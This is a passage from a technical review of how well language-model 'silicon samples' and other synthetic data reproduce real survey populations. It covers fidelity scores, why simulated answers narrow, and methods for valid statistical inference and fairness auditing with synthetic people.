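Adaptability compares the typical difference between two simulated cells with the typical difference between two real ones:

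$$A=\frac{\operatorname{median}_{i<j}\,d(m_i,m_j)}{\operatorname{median}_{i<j}\,d(s_i,s_j)},\qquad S_{\text{adapt}}=\min(A,1/A)$$

An $A$ below 1 means that the model makes groups too similar, and an $A$ above 1 means that it makes them too different. Structure measures whether the same pairs of cells are far apart in both sets of answers. It is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of distances, with negative values replaced by zero:

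$$S_{\text{struct}}=\max(0,\rho),\qquad \text{PFS}=(S_{\text{acc}}\,S_{\text{adapt}}\,S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}$$

The Population Fidelity Score (PFS) multiplies the three parts so that a good result on one can't make up for a zero on another.

In the paper's example, groups A, B and C are the same size and have average positions of 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three hypothetical models reproduce the pooled answers exactly, so a pollster who checked only the pooled answers would find no error.

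| What the model does | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the pooled answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the averages apart, to 3.34, 5 and 6.66 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the answers of B and C | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The score can be high even when a model reverses the main disagreement in the population, because structure depends on how far apart groups are and not on which side each one is on. If a model swapped A and C, every distance between groups would stay the same. Adaptability and structure would both be 1, accuracy would fall only to 0.87, and the PFS would be 0.95, higher than for the model that only exaggerates.

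Da Silva and colleagues applied the framework to four questions from the World Values Survey, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They grouped respondents into up to 687 cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, two versions of Gemma 4 (31B and E4B), two of Qwen3-VL-Thinking (8B and 2B), Llama 3.2 3B, Muse Glimmer 30B and the older Mixtral 8x7B. Including versions with extra training, they tested 164 combinations of model, question and way of reading the answers.

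Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Simply giving every cell the survey's average answer scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on accuracy, depending on the question, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. Structure was the weakest of the three parts in 159 of them.

Excluding Mixtral, the models without extra training made groups too similar in 43 of 52 combinations and too different in the other nine, all of which involved religious attendance or trust. Only one of those nine had a $\rho$ above 0.1, so the added differences were mostly between the wrong groups.

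Some of the apparent failure is noise in the survey. The cells for the happiness question contain about 39 people on average. If 30% of people in each of two cells trust others, samples of 39 from each would typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance, so even a perfect model would score below 1 on structure. But noise can't explain all of the failure, because a simple statistical model based on demographics came closer to the real answers than language models did in *Machine Bias* (Boelaert et al., 2025), a study that used the same cells. The language models it tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

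### Which groups the errors affect

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

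The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other everyday experiences. A health department that used such a sample to find who struggles to get care could conclude that everyone has about the same access. On other questions, the models exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

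In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. One of its chapters, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

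*Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a study of US survey respondents, where its models made groups look too similar. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a model that gives everyone in a group that group's likeliest answer can make both errors:

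| Real support in two groups | Simulated support | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 55% | 100% and 100% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 55% and 45% | 100% and 0% | 10 points | 100 points |

Real models are less extreme, but the same tendency would produce Pew's nearly universal answers. It would also make the direction of the error depend on the question, as Ratto found.

Silicon samples do best on familiar political questions. Verasight, a polling company, built the strongest synthetic poll it could and compared it with its own survey data. Its report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, concludes that the method can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fails within subgroups and on almost everything else. The company's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that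 synthetic data for 14 races had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Fourteen races are too few to support a strong conclusion from that difference, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people.

### Better for individuals, worse for the population

Huang and Lee tested whether a prompt that improves predictions for individuals also improves the distribution of answers. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the sex, age, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey. The models predicted how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale. Huang and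 Lee compared these predictions with those of an ordered logit model, a standard regression for ranked answers, that used the same six attributes.

They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa. If $Y$ are the real answers, $P$ the predictions and MSE the mean squared error, it is

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\operatorname{Var}(P)+(\bar Y-\bar P)^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and unrelated predictions would be expected to score 0. The table gives results for vaccine safety with the casual prompt. Distance is the Wasserstein distance in points on the scale, and spread is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers.

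| Predictor | Kappa | Distance | Spread | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1% |
| Ordered logit | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.71 | – |

In reality, 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Claude's kappa was nearly as high as the regression's, even though its predicted distribution was far less accurate. Claude's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

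Huang and Lee suggest that the neutral answers are missing because many people choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they have no opinion, while a model infers one from the profile. The problem may be more general. In another comparison they cite, people chose "not sure" 16% of the time and simulated respondents only 4%.

Changing the style of the prompt and the position of party in the profile raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, though only seven of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the question about federal oversight, formal prompts raised Claude's kappa by 0.046 on average but moved its distribution of answers 0.036 further from the real one. Its squared error also rose slightly, so kappa improved only because of changes in the spread and average of the predictions, which enter the denominator of kappa's formula. Formal prompts moved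 the other two models' distributions closer to the real one.

The prompt made Claude's distribution only slightly worse, by about a tenth of its original distance, and the study covers only two questions and 340 people. But the result is enough to show that a prompt tested on one model, or for one purpose, needs testing again for another.

The results also changed over time. When Huang and Lee repeated the casual prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety had moved closer to the real distribution, while Claude's had moved further away. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's results for the same prompt changed significantly over three months.

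A language model's survey answers can be consistent and still differ from people's. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three samples of real people. The synthetic datasets came to match one another much more closely than they matched people's answers.

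### Why the answers narrow

Language models can misrepresent a group partly because of the text they learn from. Much of what people write about a group comes from outsiders, and most text doesn't reveal its author's age, race or income. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared answers from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. For several groups, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like answers from its members. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did.

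Short profiles can make stereotypes worse. If a prompt describes someone only as a 70-year-old Catholic woman, the model must base its answers about taxes on those details alone. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested this by changing demographic details in otherwise identical profiles. Every demographic detail affected the models' answers, and some of these effects had no support in human data.

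Training models to be helpful assistants is another likely cause. After learning from text, most chat models go through supervised tuning, where they imitate good responses, and then preference training, where they learn to produce responses that raters prefer. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before preference training and $r(y)$ its score from raters. In the standard version, the ideal result of preference training is

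$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose two survey answers begin at 60% and 40%. If raters score the first just 0.2 higher and $\beta=0.1$, its share rises to 92%. Preference training can therefore turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured when the narrowing happens in one family of models, using 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey that covered 12 countries and six questions. Each profile described the person's values and religion as well as age and sex. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers, so 1 means the two match. Distance is the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution.

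| Version | Answers exactly right | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before assistant training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Preference-trained version, then trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

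The spread halved during supervised tuning and rose slightly during preference training, so preference training isn't the main cause of the narrowing in this model family. Some of the drop may be due to the original model receiving its prompt in a different format. The original model wasn't a faithful simulator either. Its answers varied too much, and always choosing each question's most common answer would have been right more often (52.6%). Several commercial models also had too little spread, including GPT-4o at 0.58, Claude Opus 4 at 0.60, GPT-5.4-mini at 0.65 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.87.

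These figures were produced at a temperature of zero, which could reduce variety. But when Ziaei raised the temperature to 1 for the survey-trained version of Tulu, only 3.7% of its answers changed and its spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For each person, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer, so sampling added little variety. Mode collapse also reduces variety in other generators, but here the answers vary too little even though the profiles still include every kind of person.

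### Training on survey answers

Training a model on real survey answers improves some scores and worsens others. In Ziaei's test, it raised the share of correct answers by 8.2 points and moved the overall distribution closer to the real one, but it reduced the spread of answers further. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the real spread in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% in Nigeria.

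Rewarding Qwen 3.5 9B for matching the distribution led it to give more correct answers but reduced its spread from 0.73 to 0.21. Mixing the survey-trained Tulu's answers with those of a model without assistant training raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data, though the spread for Nigeria was still only 0.36.

Da Silva and colleagues tested CultureLLM, which trains a model on the typical answers of one country, by adapting six models to Germany and Mexico. The Mexican training moved the models' average answers for Mexico 0.038 closer to the survey's, but the PFS for Mexico fell by 0.010. Median adaptability fell from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany. These drops are unsurprising, because training on one target answer per country does little to teach a model to distinguish between young and old Mexicans.

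A better training target may help. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 social science experiments. Ziaei reports that their strongest model's answers in new studies were 26% better aligned with the distribution of human answers than before training. Da Silva and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on whole distributions of answers. This preserved more of the differences between groups than CultureLLM did, but a version trained on the distributions of separate subgroups still scored lowest on structure. Survey training can improve the overall distribution, but there is much less evidence that it puts differences between the right groups.

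### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, without simulating individual respondents. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini and 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. It divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, making 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, the model either answered 20 times as a member of the group or estimated the percentages once.

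Asking for percentages gave a closer match than simulating individuals in 77% of the combinations and reduced the distance by an average of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the standard deviation was 0.423 too low for the simulated individuals' answers and 0.042 too high for the estimated percentages. Of all the remedies, asking for percentages improved the spread most clearly, and it needs far fewer requests than simulating individuals.

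The survey came out before the model's training data ended, so that data may have included some of the results. The groups were broad, with everyone who isn't white in a single category. They were also defined partly by ideology, which makes political answers easier to predict. The method gives only the marginal distribution of answers to each question, so a researcher who needs synthetic people with consistent sets of opinions still has to find the joint distribution.

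### Richer profiles

The interviews by Park and colleagues are the best evidence that adding detail helps. Agents based on interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when asked again, compared with about 71% for agents given only demographic attributes. But more information doesn't always help this much. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's, and were modestly more accurate than those of the same language model without the personal data.

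The difference may depend partly on what the researchers ask. The General Social Survey covers many subjects that can come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life, such as religion and family. The digital twin studies included outcomes that are harder to infer from earlier answers, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The scoring methods also differ. A model can often match a person's answer by choosing the most common one, but this does not improve a correlation score.

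Verasight tried adding people's voting records and an answer about their attitudes, and switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, these changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, with an error of 11.3 percentage points on immigration attitudes.

Richer profiles also cost more to collect. A researcher who interviews each person for two hours could ask most survey questions directly. The method therefore saves money only if the researcher can reuse the interviews for many later surveys, and by then some of the people interviewed will have changed their minds.

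## What can be concluded from synthetic people

Suppose a generator fitted to 1,000 people produces a million synthetic ones, half of whom own a car. The usual standard error of a share $p$ among $m$ people is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which comes to 0.05 percentage points. But this formula treats the million as real people chosen at random. The generator learned the share from only 1,000, and a different 1,000 would have given it a different share. Even if it makes the best possible use of its $n$ training records, the standard error is

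$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}=\sqrt{1+\frac mn}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval should therefore extend 3.1 points either side of 50%. The usual formula gives 0.1, so the interval is some 32 times too narrow.

| Synthetic records | Apparent standard error | Real standard error | How often a "95%" interval contains the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
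| 1,000 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 1.59 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 5% |

The estimate hardly improves beyond 10,000 records, but its apparent precision keeps growing. With a million records, an analyst testing whether the share equals its true value would wrongly reject the true value 95% of the time.

In 2016 Raab and colleagues proposed multiplying the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$, the factor in the formula above. This works with a single synthetic file, but only if its publisher states how many real records the generator was trained on.

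### Combining several synthetic files

If an agency releases several synthetic files, as Rubin proposed in 1993, analysts can estimate the uncertainty from the differences between them. Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, gives the rule that Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin developed for fully synthetic data:

1. The agency draws a plausible set of parameters for its model, since 1,000 people can't determine them exactly, and generates a file with those parameters. It repeats both draws until it has $M$ files.
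2. The analyst computes an estimate $q_i$ and its usual variance $v_i$ from each file.
3. The analyst averages the estimates to get $\bar q$, averages the variances to get $\bar v$, and calculates the variance between the estimates, $b=\sum(q_i-\bar q)^2/(M-1)$.
4. The variance of $\bar q$ is then

$$T=\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)b-\bar v$$

The estimates differ between files partly because the parameters differ and partly because each file is a random draw. Only the differences in parameters reflect the limits of the real sample, so the rule subtracts $\bar v$, which measures the randomness of the draws. The extra $b/M$ allows for the limited number of files.

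For example, five files of 10,000 people might give car ownership rates of 48.2%, 51.5%, 49.4%, 52.1% and 49.8%. The average is 50.2%, $b$ is 2.53 and $\bar v$ is 0.25, both in squared percentage points. $T$ is therefore 1.2 × 2.53 − 0.25 = 2.78, and the standard error is 1.67 percentage points. Pooling the 50,000 records as if they were real would have given a standard error of 0.22 points.

Five files give only a rough estimate of $b$, so the interval has to be wider than the standard error suggests. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) gives the degrees of freedom for the $t$ distribution as $(M-1)\big(1-\bar v/((1+1/M)b)\big)^2$. Here the result is 3.4, and the 95% interval extends 5.0 points either side of the estimate. $T$ can even be negative, because its formula includes a subtraction. Mathur and colleagues found that this happened less often as the number of files increased,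 and never with 50. But more files also increase the risk of exposing the real people whose data was used to generate them.

Partially synthetic data needs a different variance rule. The original people remain in every file, so $\bar v$ already estimates the uncertainty from sampling them, and the variance is $\bar v+b/M$. In a simulation, Reiter replaced 20 of 100 values and created five files. Intervals from this rule contained the true value 94.5% of the time, the same rate as intervals from the original data. The rule for fully synthetic data gave a negative variance in all 5,000 runs.

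Neither rule can correct a biased generator. In another version of the simulation, Reiter replaced only the values above 10 but drew the replacements from the whole sample. The average estimate fell from about 0 to −2.4, and the intervals contained the true value only 21% of the time.

### Deep generators and slowly shrinking errors

According to *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), the combining rules are not readily applicable to deep generators. Training a GAN gives one set of parameters rather than a draw from all the plausible ones. If an agency produced several files from the same trained GAN, they would differ only by chance, so $b$ would be close to $\bar v$ and the uncertainty calculated from the rule would be almost zero.

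Retraining the GAN for each file would not necessarily solve the problem. Deep generators are designed to smooth the data to avoid memorising it, and their training balances the errors this causes for the distribution as a whole, not for the average age or any other particular quantity. In standard statistics, errors shrink in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, so 100 times as much data makes them 10 times smaller. In a simulation by Decruyenaere and colleagues, the error in average age shrank roughly as $n^{-0.21}$ with TVAE, so 100 times as much data would make it only 2.6 times smaller. With CTGAN it hardly shrank. Confidence intervals become less reliable as the real sample grows, because they narrow faster than the errors shrink.

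In an earlier study, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere and colleagues, 2023), the same group tested the $\sqrt{1+m/n}$ correction on census data. They treated 45,222 people as the population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and generated 5,000 synthetic people from each sample. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Data | Average age: usual | Average age: corrected | Effect of age on income: usual | Effect of age on income: corrected |
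|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's 83.5% for average age is almost exactly what the formula predicts for a synthetic file as large as the real sample, and the correction fixes it. CTGAN's estimates of average age were only 1.6% too low on average, so they might well pass a fidelity check. But they varied so much from one trained model to the next that the usual standard error was about 94% too small. The group recommends simpler parametric models for data that people will use for statistical inference.

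The 2024 paper presents a correction for deep generators. To correct an average, the data holder generates a very large synthetic file, compares its average with the real sample's, and shifts every synthetic value by the difference. If the average age is 38.6 in the real sample and 40.1 in the synthetic file, the data holder subtracts 1.5 years from every synthetic age. A similar adjustment works for regression coefficients. In the simulation, corrected intervals for average age contained the true average about 95% of the time with both generators. Corrected intervals for the regression coefficients reached that level with TVAE but not with CTGAN.

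Decruyenaere and colleagues also tried the repair on a stroke trial, where the true difference in death rates between patients with and without aspirin was 0.9 percentage points. With synthetic files based on 500 patients, 7 of the 15 intervals they display wrongly excluded that difference before the repair, and none did afterward. In another test, they generated a million census records and corrected them. The resulting intervals were about as long as those from the real sample, which is the most precision that a million synthetic records can provide.

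The data holder must know in advance which quantities analysts will study, and each quantity needs its own correction. An agency that releases one file for general use can't promise valid intervals for every question.

### Correcting a language model with real answers

A silicon sample has no $n$ to put in the formula, because nobody knows how many people's views shaped the model's answer. Generating more answers also doesn't reduce the model's error. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* describes a model whose simulated answers are "yes" 50% of the time when the true share is 45%. A 95% confidence interval contains the true share 81.4% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 10.9% of the time with 1,000.

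Matching the simulated people to census totals can make the overall estimate less accurate. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, in which 30% and 70% of people support a policy, so overall support is 50%. The model estimates support at 40% and 80%, and 70% of its profiles come from the less supportive group. Its overall estimate is 52%, because the wrong mixture of people offsets most of the error in their answers. Correcting the mixture to match the census raises the estimate to 60%. The remaining error can be detected only by comparing the simulated answers with those of real people.

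Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real answers to correct a large number of predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a paper of the same name, although survey statisticians had long used the same idea for averages. Let $X_i$ be the attributes of the $n$ people interviewed and $Y_i$ their answers, let $\tilde X_j$ be the attributes of $N$ other people from the same population, and let $f$ be the model's prediction. The estimate is

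$$\hat\mu=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much the predictions count. If the model is always 12 points too high, that error enters both sums and cancels out.

Say a researcher interviews 100 people, of whom 48% say yes, and knows the attributes of another 900. The model's average prediction is 60% for the interviewees and 62% for the others. With $\lambda=0.9$, the estimate is 0.9 × 62% + (48% − 0.9 × 60%) = 49.8%. This is slightly higher than 48% because the predictions suggest that the interviewees were slightly less inclined than the others to say yes.

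The gain in precision depends on how well the model distinguishes people who say yes from people who say no. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.6, the standard error falls from 5.0 points to 4.1, as if the researcher had interviewed 148 people instead of 100. Generating more answers for the same 900 profiles would not count as adding people. If the predictions varied as much as these but were unrelated to the answers, using them with $\lambda=1$ would raise the standard error to 5.9 points, as if the researcher had interviewed only 71 people. *PPI++*, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), avoids this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data.

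Gains in real surveys are smaller than in this example. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two US surveys, with the American Community Survey as the large file. Statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7% to 12%. Language models gave smaller gains. Gains were generally smaller for regression coefficients than for averages. The paper shows that a model that explains a share $R^2$ of the variation makes $n$ interviews worth about $n/(1-R^2)$, so a gain of 11% requires an $R^2$ of 0.10.

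Real answers could also be used to train the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses, and its results favour keeping answers for the correction. But the correction works only if the interviewees are a random sample of the population, or if weights adjust for how the researcher selected them. It also fixes only one estimate at a time and does not correct the synthetic records themselves.

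### How much a simulated respondent is worth

When a researcher combines 100 interviews with 2,500 simulated answers from a model that is typically 10 points off, the expected squared error is smallest if the simulated answers together get only about 20% of the weight, as much as 25 more interviews would. Weighting every answer equally would give the simulated ones 96%.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured this equivalent for sixteen language models. If $\theta_k$ is the true share of people who choose answer $k$ and $c_k$ is the model's estimate, the model's worth in respondents is

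$$r=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_k(c_k-\theta_k)^2\big]}$$

averaged over many questions. A random sample of $r$ people would have the same mean squared error. The value belongs to the model as a whole, so asking it 1,000 times doesn't multiply $r$ by 1,000. With the best weights, combining the model with $n$ real respondents gives an estimate worth $n+r$.

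The table gives results for 961 questions from seven established survey programmes. Most of the models estimated the percentages directly. The three smallest open models answered as individuals instead, and Bang and colleagues used the probability each model assigned to each answer.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| The five open models | 6–8 |
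| Real answers from another population | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 |

The models may have seen some of these results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. So Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models were trained. On these questions, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. The polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better than elsewhere.

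Combining models adds little because they make the same mistakes. When the best model was more than five points off, the next best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right. But when a model's errors are consistent across related questions, real answers to some of those questions can help correct its estimates for the others. If a model overstates one politician's popularity by 8 points and another's by 7, a researcher who knows the real figure for one can remove most of the error for the other.

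In a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on its own were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. This rose to about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half the survey. For subgroups such as women or young voters, giving it the result for the whole population raised the equivalent sample from 27 members of the group to 163. Where the same question had been asked a few weeks earlier, the earlier result was more accurate still, equivalent to a sample of 286 respondents.

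These values are averages, and a tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error. If a researcher combines 100 interviews with a model worth 23 respondents, and the model is off by 25 points on a question, the combined estimate is biased by 4.7 points, while the standard error calculated for 123 people is 4.5 points. Confidence intervals based on a sample size of $n+r$ can therefore be too narrow. An alternative formula, based on how often intervals contain the true value, gave a worth of roughly half as many respondents on the older surveys.

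In *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, Huang and Wang (2026) find the largest number of simulated answers a researcher can add, for each weight those answers might get, while keeping the intervals valid. But methods of this kind may guarantee validity only on average across questions. Intervals that contain the truth 99% of the time for nine tenths of questions and 59% for the rest still average 95%.

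A model's worth also applies only to estimating the share of people who choose each answer, not to estimating the effects of experiments. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* reports that GPT-4's estimates of those effects were larger than the human ones in 68.4% of scenario studies and 52.9% of text-based survey experiments. A researcher who planned a study around an effect twice its true size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

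### Testing AI systems on synthetic people

False precision also affects developers who test AI systems on synthetic people. Suppose a system fails 4% of the majority and 40% of a group that makes up 1% of users. Its real failure rate is 4.36%. If the synthetic test set omits the group, the measured rate is 4% no matter how often the system fails that group.

Generating more synthetic members of a group doesn't make up for having data on only a few real ones. If a system works for all of 20 randomly chosen members, its failure rate in the group could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it also worked for 2,000 synthetic copies of those 20, this limit would appear to fall to 0.15%, although the developer would have learned nothing more about the group.

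A fairness audit can fail even when the group is present in the right numbers. Suppose a program identifies ill patients by a symptom that 80% of them have in the majority but only 50% in a minority. It misses 20% of ill patients in the majority and 50% in the minority. If one in ten ill patients belongs to the minority and the generator gives both groups the overall symptom rate, 77% of the ill patients in each synthetic group have the symptom. In an audit on this data, the program would miss 23% of ill patients in each group and appear to treat the groups equally. An auditor could also make the opposite error and mistake a false association, like the one PATE-GAN created between sex and the outcome, for discrimination.

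Some generators remove group differences on purpose. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, describe methods that look for the distribution $Q$ closest to the fitted one, $\hat P$, that is also fair enough:

$$\min_Q D(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Fair}(Q)\ge\tau$$

Fairness in synthetic data can be defined by how equally a given classifier treats two groups. A method that uses this definition changes the synthetic people until the classifier looks fair, so auditing that classifier on them would be circular. Such data may be useful for training, but testing a classifier requires data that represents people as they are.

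Most direct comparisons of synthetic and real data concern training. Kuo and colleagues and Alattal and colleagues, for example, trained models on synthetic patients and tested them on original records. Wyllie and colleagues also compared testing on synthetic data with testing on original data, and only the tests on original data showed that their classifiers were getting worse. Developers can limit the harm from a poor generator by using synthetic people to choose a system's settings and real people to test it. The generator may still make the system worse, but it can't inflate the test results.

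Simulated users that try out a chatbot or rate its answers raise the same problem. Suppose 60% of real users are satisfied with system A and 65% with system B. An equal error in both figures would cancel out when the systems are compared, as in survey experiments. But if the simulation overstates satisfaction with A by 15 points and with B by 7, A will appear better, at 75% to 72%. Simulating users with several models may not expose the mistake. Bang and colleagues cite a study of six models in which Zerhoudi found that agreement between simulators can hide errors they share.

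In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) estimate these errors from earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic results. They tested the method on opinion surveys and on AI evaluations in which a model scored the answers in place of people. The method requires the new task to resemble the earlier ones, so tests on office workers would be a poor guide to how far simulated pensioners differ from real ones. Developers can also have a random sample of real users rate the systems and apply prediction-powered inference. To check a particular group, they need enough real members of it to measure the simulation's error for that group.
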